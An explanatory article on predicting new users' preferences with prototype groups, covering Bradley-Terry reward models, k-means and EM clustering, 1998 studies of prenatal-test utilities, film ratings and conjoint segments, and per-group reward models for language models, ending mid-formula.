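# Grouping users into prototypes to predict the preferences of new users

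## Predicting the preferences of a user who has given little feedback

A preference model predicts which of two answers to a prompt a person would choose. It takes the prompt and one answer at a time and returns a numerical score, and the answer with the higher score is the predicted choice. Developers usually call it a reward model because they use the score as the reward when they train a language model further.

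People have different preferences, and a new user has few or no recorded choices from which to predict them. One approach is to learn a small number of typical preference patterns, or prototypes, from earlier users, then match the new user to one prototype or a mix of several. This requires much less data, but it introduces some error because no real person matches a prototype exactly.

### Learning scores from comparisons

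The data for predicting preferences are comparisons, in which one user looks at two outputs for the same prompt and marks the better one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an early and influential case, the InstructGPT models, for which the team hired about 40 contractors to write and judge answers. The judges ranked between four and nine answers per prompt, and a ranking of nine contains 36 comparisons. The team trained a reward model on rankings from about 33,000 prompts, then used its scores as the reward when training the language model with reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a second use of the reward model, called best-of-N sampling, which needs no further training: generate several answers, score them all and keep the best.

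The step from scores to choices normally goes through the Bradley-Terry model. If two answers have scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability that the person picks the first is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 100 to every score would not change any prediction. This is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a reward model as a proxy built from comparisons rather than an absolute measure.

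The model is trained on recorded choices between answers. For each comparison, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer the person picked. If the model gave that answer a probability of 73%, the loss is 0.31; if the person had picked the other answer, the loss would have been 1.31. An optimiser then adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss. The model is typically a pretrained language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. Some newer designs, such as the generative reward models in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), write a critique of an answer before scoring it, but the Bradley-Terry form is still more common.

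The formula has no term for who is choosing, so if two people disagree about the same pair, a single set of scores can only treat the disagreement as noise. How much accuracy this loses depends on the people. Ouyang and colleagues found that their training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Their reward models predicted the choices of labelers in the training set with 72.4% accuracy and those of labelers held out of it with 69.6%. A loss of under three points is a decent argument for using one model for everybody. But the company had screened its contractors, given them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room, so they were surely more alike than the public is. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024) criticize this practice in *PAL*, arguing that rigid rubrics remove the differences between annotators before anyone can study them.

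### Four designs and a user with five comparisons

Suppose a new user has answered five comparisons. What a system can do with them depends on a choice its designer made much earlier.

A pooled model is a single preference model trained on everyone's comparisons and used for everyone. It assumes that people share one set of scores, so the user's five comparisons don't change its predictions for that user. Suppose six users in ten always prefer the concise answer and four always prefer the detailed one. The best pooled model scores concise answers higher, so it is wrong every time for the four who prefer detail. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that such a model can behave like a hidden social welfare function, a rule nobody openly adopted for weighing some people's interests against others'.

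An individual model learns only from one user's comparisons. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, note that in theory it gives the best possible personalisation if the user supplies enough data. Five comparisons are far too few, even for a very simple model that scores an answer by a weighted sum of ten features, such as length and formality. If the five pairs differ in independent ways, the weights can be set to reproduce any of the 32 possible patterns of choices. A perfect fit to those five choices is therefore very weak evidence about the sixth.

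*Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) argues for training one model per group of users as a compromise, because a model for each user is impractical and a single model for all users is not optimal. The simplest version uses hard assignment, which places each user in exactly one group. This assumes that the population falls into a handful of kinds and that the new user belongs to one of them. The five comparisons are then needed only to choose among, say, four trained models. This can fail if the comparisons lead to the wrong choice or if none of the models suits the user. Dong and colleagues instead gave each new synthetic user the model of the most similar earlier user, but this did only marginally better than the pooled model.

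The remaining design describes a user by mixture weights, which are non-negative numbers that sum to one and set how much each prototype counts. Chen and colleagues build PAL on this idea, which assumes that the user lies somewhere between the prototypes. With four prototypes, there are three free numbers to fit. Five answers are enough to fit them, but not reliably, because one changed answer may move the weights a long way. The weights also cannot represent a taste more extreme than every prototype, because they can only interpolate.

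Mixture weights are easy to confuse with probabilities of group membership because both are non-negative and sum to one. A weight of 0.5 on each of two prototypes describes a person halfway between them, whereas a probability of 0.5 for each describes a person who belongs wholly to one when the data do not yet show which. With more data, the weights should stay near 0.5 and the probabilities should move towards 0 and 1.

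Seen users are those whose comparisons were in the training data, and all others are unseen users. Chen and colleagues report accuracy separately for the two groups, because predicting a seen user's choice on a new pair is a different task from predicting the choices of an unseen user. *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (2025) defines the cold-start problem, a term from recommender systems, as the situation in which a system has little information about a user or an item. Here the term refers only to users. The usual response is few-shot adaptation, which fits only the user-specific part of the model to a handful of comparisons and leaves the shared part fixed. In PAL, the user-specific part is the user's weights on the prototypes. In the version analysed in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu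 and colleagues, 2024), it is a short list of parameters applied to features learned from earlier users' data.

What counts as "a handful" varies, though. Dong and colleagues test adaptation with 30, 100 and 300 comparisons per new user. A user who has compared only five pairs has given much less feedback than that.

### Forming the groups

The groups usually come from one of two old procedures. Both are easy to follow in an example with a few users and a single trait, how often a person picks the longer of two answers.

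K-means needs a number of groups and a starting guess for the centre of each. It then repeatedly assigns each user to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its users. For example, six users might pick the longer answer 20%, 30%, 40%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, with poor starting guesses of 20% and 30% for the two centres. In the first round, only the 20% user joins the lower centre. The other five join the upper one, which moves to their average of 62%. The 30% and 40% users are now nearer to the lower centre, so they switch, and the centres move to 30% and 80%. Another round changes nothing, so k-means stops with three users in each group.

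With real preferences, users are points in a space of many dimensions, but the steps are the same. *P-GenRM* (2026), a system for personalised reward modelling, converts users' preferences into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent their content, and runs K-means on them to get its initial prototypes. K-means uses only distances, so even in the small example it has the weakness of treating an 80% share from five choices the same as an 80% share from five hundred.

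Expectation-maximisation (EM) also alternates between assigning users to groups and refitting the groups, but during fitting it gives each user a probability of belonging to each group. For example, four users might make ten choices each and pick the longer answer 9, 7, 4 and 2 times. EM could start from a guess that users in group A pick it 70% of the time and users in group B 40%, with the two groups kept equally common throughout.

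The expectation step calculates how probable each user's record is under each group. For the user with 7 out of 10, the record is about 6.3 times as probable under A as under B, so this user counts as 86% A and 14% B. The four users count as 99%, 86%, 13% and 1% A. The maximisation step then recomputes each group's rate, weighting every user's choices by these percentages. A's rate rises to 78% and B's falls to 33%. A second round gives 79% and 31%, and the rates settle at about 80% and 31%.

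Each round of EM raises the likelihood of the data, but the procedure typically ends at a local maximum, as *Smoothing of, and Parameter Estimation from, Noisy Biophysical Recordings* notes, so the result depends on the starting guess. If both groups start at 55%, the average of the four users, every user counts as half A and half B, both rates come out at 55% again, and the groups never separate. The usual precaution is to run EM from several different starts and keep the best result.

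The same loop works for a preference model, with a reward model replacing each rate. The user's record is then a list of comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability of each comparison's outcome.

### Placing one new user

Suppose earlier users have already been grouped into prototypes. A user who fits prototype A picks the longer answer 80% of the time, while one who fits prototype B picks it 30% of the time. A new user picks the longer answer in four out of five comparisons.

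Under A, the probability of that sequence of choices is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.0819. Under B, it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.0057. The likelihood ratio is about 14.4. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the user belongs to A is 14.4/15.4, or about 0.94. Hard assignment would use only A and predict an 80% chance that the user chooses the longer answer. Weighting A's prediction by 0.94 and B's by 0.06 gives 77%.

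The observed frequency in the user's own record is also 0.8, but with five observations its standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 5), or about 0.18. Two standard errors below 0.8 is 0.44, so the five choices alone do little to rule out that the user has no preference about length. The prototypes make the answer look much firmer because they allow only two possibilities.

The 0.94 probability of A is also sensitive to a single choice and to the sizes of the groups. Had the user picked the longer answer three times instead of four, it would have dropped to 0.61. If only one earlier user in ten had belonged to A, four out of five would give 0.62, so the calculation should include group sizes. *Challenges and Solutions for Bandits in the Wild* (2026) describes a method for making recommendations to new users before they have given any feedback. It averages the groups' expected responses, weighted by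 the probability that the user belongs to each group. Some misplacement is unavoidable. With equal priors and five comparisons, about 6% of true A users and 16% of true B users land in the wrong group by chance.

So far we have assumed that the user is an A or a B. If the user's true rate of picking the longer answer is instead 0.55, they will pick it exactly four times in five about 21% of the time. The record above is therefore not unusual for them, and the system still reports 0.94 for A. That figure only compares A with B, so it is not evidence that either one fits. A rate of 0.55 lies midway between the prototypes, so hard assignment is off by 0.25 whichever one it picks. In the Bradley-Terry model, a rate of 0.55 corresponds to a score advantage of 0.2 for the longer answer, and a rate of 0.8 to an advantage of 1.4. A language model trained on A's scores would therefore get about seven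 times as much reward for length as this user's preferences justify.

More data does not help. If the user goes on to give 100 comparisons and picks the longer answer in 55 of them, the probability of prototype B is 0.92. After 200 comparisons at the same rate, it is above 0.99, even though B predicts that the user will pick the longer answer only 30% of the time and the actual rate is 55%.

Prototype bias is the error caused by the distance between the user and the best-fitting prototype or mixture, and it remains however much data the user gives. Estimation variance is the error from fitting a model to few comparisons, and it shrinks as comparisons accumulate. For the user at 0.55, the individual frequency has a standard error of 0.22 after five comparisons, roughly as bad as the prototype's fixed error of 0.25. After 100 comparisons, the standard error falls to 0.05, while the prototype's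 error is still 0.25. For a true A user, hard assignment has a typical error of 0.12 after five comparisons, against 0.18 for the user's own frequency. Prototypes therefore help when a user has made few comparisons, and mostly for users who resemble them.

Mixture weights would correct this particular misfit given enough comparisons, since equal weights on A and B give exactly 0.55. But after only five comparisons, the weights that best fit four out of five are 1 on A and 0 on B, which is the same result as hard assignment.

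Another possibility is to let a user belong to no group. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) uses such a rule in one of its comparison methods. A new user starts on the pooled model. After each choice, the user joins the group that best predicts the choices so far, provided that group's log-likelihood is not too far below that of a model fitted to the user alone. If no group qualifies, the user stays isolated. The permitted gap grows with the logarithm of the number of choices, while the gap caused by a real misfit grows in proportion to that number, so a user at 0.55 who keeps answering will eventually qualify for neither group. After 100 comparisons, the log-likelihood under even the better prototype is 13.5 below that under the user's own rate. After the first five, in which the user chose the longer answer four times, the gap to A is zero, so the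 user joins A.

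## Three studies from 1998: patients, film ratings and shoppers

In 1998, researchers were already placing new people among learned preference groups and arguing about what such groups leave out. They studied pregnant women choosing medical tests, people rating films and shoppers comparing products. The trade-off between prototype bias and estimation variance was the same, although none of this work involved language models.

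### Prenatal tests

To recommend a prenatal test, an adviser needs to know how likely each outcome is and how good or bad it would be for this particular patient. Medical studies supply the probabilities. The values, called utilities, differ from woman to woman, so someone has to ask each patient about hers.

The standard way to measure a woman's preferences is with a gamble. The birth of a healthy baby after a healthy pregnancy gets a utility of 1, and her own death gets 0. For any outcome in between, the interviewer asks what chance of the best outcome, with death as the alternative, she would find exactly as acceptable as having the in-between outcome for certain. If she says 0.9, that outcome has a utility of 0.9. *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem* (Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues, 1998) used a simplified medical model with one disease (Down's syndrome), two tests and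 22 outcomes. *Utilities as Random Variables* (Chajewska and Koller, 2000) reports that interviewers in this field got through about ten outcomes an hour and that, according to practitioners, inconsistent answers became much more common after the first few questions. At that rate, an interview covering all 22 outcomes would take over two hours, and the later answers would be the least reliable.

Chajewska and colleagues wanted to ask new patients far fewer questions and fill in the rest using answers from women who had already completed the full interview. To compare two women's utilities, they measured how much worse off one woman would be if she followed the advice meant for the other. Ordinary distance between two lists of 22 numbers would count every outcome equally, although a disagreement about a very improbable outcome hardly affects which test is best.

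Let $u$ be a woman's own utility function and $p$ another woman's. A strategy is a full plan, such as "take one test, and if the result is negative, stop". Let $s_u$ and $s_p$ be the strategies with the highest expected utility under $u$ and $p$. The utility loss is

$$UL(u,p) = EU_u(s_u) - EU_u(s_p)$$

where both expected utilities use the woman's own values. Suppose testing is worth 0.96 to Anna and no testing 0.90, while for Beth the values are 0.95 and 0.97. Beth's advice would cost Anna 0.06, and Anna's would cost Beth 0.02. The distance between them is the average, 0.04. Two women with the same best strategy are at distance zero, however much their utilities differ.

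The clustering starts with each woman in her own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. Each cluster's prototype is a real member, the one whose best strategy would cause the others the smallest total loss in utility. The risk of Down's syndrome rises with the mother's age, which can change the best strategy, so the researchers formed separate clusters for each age. They could use the whole database for each age because they assumed that utilities don't depend on age.

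Placing a new patient was harder, because finding the nearest prototype directly would require her full utility function, which the method was meant to avoid asking for. The researchers built a decision tree of yes-or-no questions, in which she is asked whether she prefers one outcome to another, or to a gamble with fixed odds. Both are easier for her than naming the odds herself. At each step, the algorithm picks the question that most reduces the entropy of the cluster labels, so that the women on each side of the split are concentrated in as few clusters as possible. It avoids gambles whose odds fall among closely spaced utilities, because a patient who is nearly indifferent can't answer reliably. Each branch ends in a cluster, and the patient receives the best strategy for that cluster's prototype at her age.

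The database held 70 utility functions, 55 of them complete. The model allowed 18 strategies, but only four were best for anybody in the database, the same four at every age. The women therefore fell into four clusters with a distance of zero inside each. Prototype bias, measured by decision quality, was zero for these 55 women. The tree for teenage patients needed at most six questions and the one for 45-year-olds at most five, compared with 22 harder questions in a full interview.

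Chajewska and colleagues measured the loss for new patients by holding some women out, building the clusters and trees from the rest, and comparing the advice each held-out woman received with the best advice for her. The loss fell steadily as the database grew. It was higher for 45-year-olds than for younger patients, probably because Down's syndrome and miscarriage are more likely at that age, so small differences in utilities change the best strategy more often. The researchers call the error minimal, but they show it only as curves, and 55 women are a small sample to support that claim.

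Four strategies covered everyone, but the loss was lower with somewhat more than four clusters. Women with the same best strategy could have very different utilities, and the tree classifies them by their utilities. This suggests that much of the remaining loss came from assigning new patients to the wrong clusters, since the prototypes fitted well. With too many clusters, overfitting raised the loss again.

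Having only four strategies to choose from helped a great deal here. A preference model has to rank answers that nobody listed in advance, so a difference in taste that never affects a choice among four strategies could easily affect a choice between two answers. The group's later work moved away from fixed clusters and trees. Chajewska and Koller estimated a continuous distribution of utilities, and Chajewska (2000) described a procedure that asks questions until the expected utility loss falls below a chosen threshold.

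### Film ratings and the cold start

In *Empirical Analysis of Predictive Algorithms for Collaborative Filtering*, Breese, Heckerman and Kadie (1998) put grouping to a harder test by comparing it with methods that don't group users. Collaborative filtering predicts what a person will like from other people's recorded preferences, without looking at the content of the items. The researchers, all at Microsoft, used film ratings from 0 to 5 on the site EachMovie, two weeks of American television viewing, and visits to sections of Microsoft's website.

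Their cluster model assumes that each user belongs to one hidden class and that, within a class, a user's votes on different items are independent. The probability of a user being in class $c$ and giving votes $v_1,\dots,v_n$ is then

$$P(c, v_1,\dots,v_n) = P(c)\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(v_i \mid c)$$

EM estimates the size of each class and its voting probabilities. The researchers chose the number of classes by how well each version of the model fit the data, adjusted for complexity, and got three classes for television, seven for the website and nine for films. The website classes were easy to interpret. One consisted of people looking for technical support, and another of people interested in Office products.

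The model uses a new user's known votes to estimate the probability that the user belongs to each class. It then weights each class's expected rating by that probability, as in the earlier example with prototypes A and B.

The correlation method uses every earlier user as a possible guide. For user $a$ and item $j$, it predicts

$$p_{a,j} = \bar v_a + \kappa\sum_i w(a,i)\,(v_{i,j}-\bar v_i)$$

where $\bar v_a$ is the user's average rating, $w(a,i)$ is the correlation between the ratings of users $a$ and $i$ on items they both rated, and $\kappa$ scales the weights so that their absolute values sum to one. Suppose a user's average is 3. One earlier user, with a correlation of 0.8, rated the film one point above their own average, and another, with a correlation of −0.4, rated it two points below theirs. Both point upwards, and the prediction is 3 + (0.8 + 0.8)/1.2, or about 4.3. Neighbour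 methods for language models, which come up later, have the same basic logic.

The correlation method is weak when a user has rated very few films. If two people have only one rated film in common, and both ratings differ from the raters' own averages, the formula gives a correlation of exactly 1 or −1, as if one person's ratings perfectly predicted the other's.

To test this situation, Breese and colleagues revealed only two, five or ten votes from each test user and predicted the rest. They measured the average error of film predictions in rating points. For all three datasets, they also scored ranked lists on a scale from 0 to 100, giving more credit for liked items near the top. The table includes a baseline that recommends the most popular items to everyone.

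| Data and score | Method | 2 votes known | 5 votes known | 10 votes known |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Films, average error (lower is better) | Cluster model | 1.127 | 1.144 | 1.138 |
| | Correlation | 1.257 | 1.139 | 1.069 |
| Films, ranking (higher is better) | Cluster model | 38.06 | 36.68 | 34.98 |
| | Correlation | 41.60 | 42.33 | 41.46 |
| | Most popular | 30.80 | 28.90 | 28.01 |
| Television, ranking | Cluster model | 19.55 | 18.85 | 22.51 |
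| | Correlation | 39.44 | 43.23 | 43.47 |
| | Most popular | 20.17 | 19.53 | 19.04 |
| Website, ranking | Cluster model | 57.03 | 54.83 | 47.83 |
| | Correlation | 60.64 | 57.89 | 51.47 |
| | Most popular | 49.14 | 46.91 | 41.14 |

The film errors closely resemble the trade-off described earlier. With two ratings, the cluster model was clearly better. With five, the methods differed by only 0.005, well below the 0.023 needed for statistical significance. With ten, correlation was clearly better. When the researchers revealed all but one of a user's ratings, the correlation method's error fell to 0.994 and the cluster model's only to 1.103. Extra ratings helped the correlation method, which could use them to describe the individual, much more than the cluster model, which could use them only to choose among nine classes.

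Prototype bias may not explain all of this. To save computing time, the researchers trained the cluster model on only the 300 most popular films but tested it on about 1,600, which must have made its predictions worse. The users also differ from column to column, because a person with only six ratings can't be included in the ten-rating test. Comparisons between methods within a column are safer, because the test cases were the same.

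Grouping users worked much less well for ranking items. Correlation scored higher in every test, although its lead on the website data with ten known visits was within the margin of error. On the television data, the cluster model did no better than recommending the most popular programmes until ten of a viewer's programmes were known. Three classes were evidently too few to capture what people watch. The correlation method also had some additions that helped it in the ranking tests. One was an assumed default vote for items a user hadn't rated, which made the method less dependent on the few items two users had in common.

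The cluster model came first in only two of the 16 combinations of data, test and score. The correlation method and a Bayesian network, which predicts each item from a person's votes on a few related items, were each best or statistically tied for best in ten. The network did well throughout on the website data, but on film rankings with two known ratings it scored 28.64, below the popularity baseline. A simpler similarity method came first in that test, with 42.45. Grouping users therefore had an advantage with very little data in one of these tests but not in others.

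The term "cold start" also dates from these years. In *Methods and Metrics for Cold-Start Recommendations* (2002), Schein, Popescul and colleagues used it mainly for new items that nobody had rated. In a footnote, they said that recommending to new users is also a cold-start problem, and credited a 1997 workshop paper by H. Guo with using the term earlier for customers whose preferences are almost unknown.

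Their own method is an early relative of mixture weights. It gives each person $p$ a probability $P(z \mid p)$ for each hidden class $z$, and the probability that the person's next film is $m$ is

$$P(m \mid p) = \sum_z P(z \mid p)\,P(m \mid z)$$

The model draws a class separately for each film, so a person can permanently belong half to one class and half to another. The cluster model of Breese and colleagues doesn't allow this.

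Schein and colleagues adapted this model to describe films by their actors, and used a step called folding in to add new films. Like few-shot adaptation, folding in fits only the part of the model specific to the newcomer. Here that part is the film's class weights, which EM estimates from the cast. They tested the model on 331 films held out of 1,682. When every person received the same number of recommendations, the model scored 0.637 at predicting who would rate which film, compared with 0.584 for a method that learned from each person separately and 0.5 for random guessing. But when the system could recommend more films to some people than to others, the model scored 0.743, while simply putting the most active raters first scored 0.747.

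### Shoppers and the objection to segments

Marketing researchers faced a similar problem. In conjoint analysis, shoppers rate or choose between product descriptions that differ in features such as price and size, and a statistical model estimates how much each feature is worth to them. These values, called partworths, work like the feature weights in a simple preference model.

A finite mixture model divides shoppers into segments and estimates one list of partworths for each. Chen et al. (2017) point out in *Modeling Multimodal Continuous Heterogeneity in Conjoint Analysis* that such a model captures differences between segments but not within them. To make a prediction for one shopper, an analyst can average the segments' partworths, weighted by the probability that the shopper belongs to each segment.

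Like mixture weights, this average can't go beyond the range of the segments. In *Hierarchical Bayes Versus Finite Mixture Conjoint Analysis Models* (2002), Andrews, Ansari and Currim cite Greg Allenby and Peter Rossi's *Marketing Models of Consumer Heterogeneity* (1998), among other works, for this objection. If the most price-sensitive segment has a price partworth of −2, the model can't describe a shopper at −3, however many ratings that shopper provides. A few segments therefore understate how much shoppers differ, and the error is largest for people with the most unusual preferences.

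The alternative is a hierarchical Bayes model, which gives every shopper a separate list of partworths and assumes that these lists follow a continuous distribution across the population, usually a normal one. The model learns the average and spread of that distribution from everyone's data. It then combines them with each shopper's own ratings. For a single partworth, when the population's mean and spread are known, the estimate is

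$$\hat\beta_i = w\,b_i + (1-w)\,\mu, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s_i^2}$$

Here $b_i$ is the estimate from the shopper's own ratings, $s_i$ is its standard error, $\mu$ is the population mean and $\tau$ is the standard deviation across shoppers. Moving the estimate from $b_i$ towards $\mu$ is called shrinkage. The shrinkage is large when the shopper's own data are unreliable and very small when they are plentiful.

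Suppose a partworth has a population mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A segment model with two equally common segments, at 0.5 and 1.5, has the same mean and standard deviation. The estimate from a new shopper's ratings alone is 2. If that estimate has a standard error of 1, hierarchical Bayes gives 1.20 and the segment model gives 1.23, so the choice of model hardly matters. If more ratings reduce the standard error to 0.25, hierarchical Bayes gives 1.80, while the segment model gives 1.50, its upper limit.

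Shrinkage can also make estimates worse. If the population really consists of those two segments, and a shopper from the upper one has an own-data estimate of 1.5 with a standard error of 0.5, the segment model gives 1.38 and hierarchical Bayes only 1.25. The hierarchical Bayes estimate is lower because, under a normal distribution, shoppers near the average are the most common, but this population has none.

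In *Hierarchical Bayes*, a later book chapter, Allenby and Rossi claim that dozens of studies favour a continuous distribution over a discrete one. Defenders of segments did not insist that people come in a few identical types. In *Discrete and Continuous Representations of Unobserved Heterogeneity in Choice Modeling*, Wedel, Kamakura and colleagues (1999) reviewed both approaches and listed tests of the nature of heterogeneity as a subject for further research. Wedel and Kamakura later wrote in a book on market segmentation that it was an empirical question which approach suits which conditions.

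Andrews and colleagues tried to answer this question by simulating shoppers whose true partworths were known. Each dataset had 150 shoppers who rated 18 or 27 products. The shoppers came from one, two or three underlying groups, with some variation inside each group. The researchers compared the estimated partworths with the true ones and predicted each shopper's ratings of eight further products. Segments and hierarchical Bayes did equally well on both measures. Models fitted to one shopper at a time overfitted, as one would expect with 13 numbers to estimate from as few as 18 ratings.

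This is good evidence that segments can predict individuals well, but the design somewhat favoured them. The variance inside each group was 0.05 or 0.10, while the researchers drew the groups' own partworths uniformly from −1.7 to 1.7, a variance of about 0.96. In the datasets with two or three groups, most shoppers were therefore fairly close to a segment centre. A population with more people far from every centre would be a tougher test of Allenby and Rossi's objection.

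Hierarchical Bayes has also performed well when its assumption is wrong. In a 2023 simulation, Goeken found that the standard version was highly robust even when preferences formed several separate peaks. Kim, Menzefricke and Feinberg (2004) accept that differences between people are surely not discrete, but cite studies in which the choice of distribution made little or no practical difference. The two-segment calculation above shows one possible reason. With noisy data, both methods pull their estimates of an unusual shopper's preferences strongly towards the average.

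Segments that predict well are not necessarily real. In 16 of the simulated datasets, all the shoppers came from a single group. Andrews and colleagues chose the number of segments with a standard criterion that penalises extra ones, but it still selected two or more in 12 of those 16 datasets. The extra segments probably helped approximate variation within the single group. Allenby and Rossi complain in their chapter that researchers often wrongly assert that a few homogeneous groups exist, and this result shows how easily that can happen.

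## One reward model per group of annotators

Marketing researchers gave each segment of shoppers its own partworths. In 2024, Park and colleagues applied the same idea to language models, training a separate reward model and fine-tuning a separate language model for each group of annotators. They also proved an upper limit on the total reward annotators lose by sharing a model with their group.

### Fitting the groups

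The method starts from a representation that all annotators share. A pretrained language model turns a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ into a long list of numbers, often thousands of them. A learned function $\psi$ then condenses the list to $q$ numbers, where $q$ is much smaller. Each annotator $i$ has a vector $\theta_i$ of $q$ weights, and their reward for an answer is the weighted sum

$$r_i(x,y) = \theta_i \cdot \psi(x,y)$$

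Algorithm 1 in the paper learns $\psi$ and all the personal vectors together from everyone's comparisons. Algorithm 3 does the grouping. It keeps $\psi$ and replaces the $N$ personal vectors with $K$ group vectors, chosen to maximise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{k=1,\dots,K}\ \sum_{j=1}^{m}\log P_k(o_{ij})$$

Here $o_{ij}$ is the $j$th of annotator $i$'s $m$ choices, and $P_k$ is the probability that group $k$'s reward model assigns to that choice. Because of the inner maximum, each annotator counts only towards the group model that best fits their choices.

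The four users from the earlier EM example picked the longer answer 9, 7, 4 and 2 times out of ten. If the procedure starts from rates of 70% for group A and 40% for group B, the first two users fit A better and the other two fit B better. A's rate becomes 16 out of 20, or 80%, and B's becomes 6 out of 20, or 30%. No user switches groups after that, so the procedure stops. EM settled at 80% and 31% because it counted every user partly towards both groups. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) has a softer version, leaky EM, in which each group's model also learns slightly from people outside the group.

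Once Algorithm 3 has the group vectors, it records the best-fitting group for each annotator. It then trains one policy per group, in practice a fine-tuned language model, to maximize the reward from that group's reward model. The output is $K$ language models and a list of each annotator's group.

Finding the best group vectors exactly is hard because the vectors and the group assignments depend on each other. The paper's practical version, ClusterDPO, therefore improves them over repeated rounds. It uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. ClusterDPO first picks $K$ annotators at random and trains one language model on each annotator's data. In every later round, it draws $K$ annotators, moves each one to the group whose model best fits their choices, and trains the group models a little further on those annotators'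 data. After the last round, it assigns every annotator to a group.

The initial random choice of annotators could matter a lot. If the population consists of four equally large groups, four randomly chosen annotators come from four different groups only about 9% of the time. Later rounds may correct a bad start, but they aren't guaranteed to, so it is sensible to run the procedure several times, as with EM.

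Developers also can't use the objective to choose the number of groups, $K$. Adding a group never worsens the best achievable fit to the training data, so by this measure one group per annotator is ideal. Choosing $K$ requires held-out data or a penalty for extra groups, and conjoint simulations by Andrews and colleagues showed that using a standard penalty can still produce several segments when only one exists.

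### What the error bound covers

Theorem 3.4 in the paper is about the loss from using a group's policy. For one annotator, this is the expected reward of a target policy, such as the best one for that person, minus the expected reward of the group's policy. The annotator's own true reward function measures both. The theorem limits the total over all $N$ annotators. Divided by $N$, and without the terms for the confidence level and for learning $\psi$, it has the form

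$$\text{average loss} \;\le\; C\left(\frac{qK\log(m/q)}{m} + \bar D^{\,2}\right)^{1/4}$$

The first term in the brackets is estimation variance. It grows with the number of groups $K$ and shrinks as each annotator makes more comparisons. The second term, $\bar D$, is the average label discrepancy between an annotator's data and the pooled data of their group. It is a form of prototype bias that falls as groups become smaller and their members more alike, reaching zero when each annotator has their own group.

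Label discrepancy measures how differently two sets of comparisons would judge the same reward function. For annotators $i$ and $j$, it is

$$\mathrm{disc}(i,j) = \max_{r}\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_i[\log P_r(o)] - \mathbb{E}_j[\log P_r(o)]\,\Big|$$

where $\mathbb{E}_i$ is the average over annotator $i$'s comparisons and the maximum covers every reward function the model could represent. If some reward function explains one person's choices well and the other's badly, the discrepancy is large.

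If length is the only feature, a reward function is a single number $s$, the extra reward it gives the longer answer. In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-probabilities of the two possible choices differ by $s$, so if two annotators pick the longer answer at rates $p_i$ and $p_j$, their average log-probabilities differ by $(p_i-p_j)s$. If the model allows $s$ to be at most 2, the discrepancy is 1.0 between annotators at 80% and 30%, and 0.5 between a user at 55% and a group at 80%. More comparisons from that user would help estimate this discrepancy more precisely but would not reduce it.

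Discrepancy can also be positive between two annotators with identical preferences if one judged easy pairs and the other judged hard ones, because the definition compares whole distributions of comparisons, including which answers people saw. The theory avoids this by assuming that everyone's pairs come from the same source, which is often untrue of real annotation data.

The guarantee is weak. Because of the fourth root, halving the variance part of the bound takes about sixteen times as many comparisons per annotator, instead of the four times a square root would need. Park and colleagues attribute the slower rate mainly to the proof having to hold for every possible assignment of annotators to groups. The main variance term also doesn't shrink as annotators join, although a larger group supplies more data for its shared model, which is the usual reason for grouping people. The true error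 may therefore be much smaller than the bound.

The limit also applies only to the total loss across annotators in the training data. A total loss of 2 across 100 annotators could mean that each loses 0.02, or that 99 lose nothing and one badly matched person loses 2. A new user could join the group that best explains their first few choices, by the same rule that placed the annotators, but the theorem doesn't cover how well that would work, including the risk of choosing the wrong group after five comparisons.

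Other methods involve the same trade-off in a different form. *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation* (2025) pools a user's data with that of similar users, which requires a threshold for how similar they must be. A stricter threshold admits fewer users, which reduces bias but increases noise. The paper recommends a strict threshold where mixing groups would do more harm than noise, as in healthcare, education or work with annotators from very different regions.

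A group's reward model pools the preferences of everyone in the group, so it can misjudge them in the way that *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes for pooled models. Suppose 70% of a group slightly prefer answer A, with a score lead of 1, and the other 30% strongly prefer B, with a lead of 4. The average lead is 0.5 in favour of B, but members of the group choose A about 51.7% of the time, so a model fitted to their choices scores A higher. A person's choices barely reveal whether their lead for B is 3 or 4, since they would choose B almost every time in either case. Aouad and colleagues show that, for normally distributed features, the fitted weights are an average of people's weights that counts people with the strongest preferences least. Grouping people by the direction of their preferences would separate the two camps, but differences in strength within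 each camp would still cause the same problem.

### A short vector for a new user

Park and colleagues handle new users without using the groups. Their Algorithm 2 is few-shot adaptation. It freezes $\psi$ and fits only a new vector $\theta_0$ to the new user's comparisons by maximum likelihood. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case performance, relative to a reference policy, across all the reward functions that remain plausible given those comparisons. Algorithm 3 omits this worst-case step because it would have to cover every possible assignment of annotators to groups.

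A shared representation greatly reduces the number of parameters. Suppose the language model produces 4,096 raw features, $q$ is 10 and there are 100 annotators. Giving each annotator separate weights on the raw features would take 409,600 parameters. A linear shared representation takes 40,960, plus 1,000 for the personal vectors. Each new user adds 10 more.

Theorem 3.2 bounds the new user's loss. Without the constants and the confidence terms, it is

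$$\text{loss} \;\le\; C'\sqrt{\frac{q}{m} + \frac{qL}{Nm}}$$

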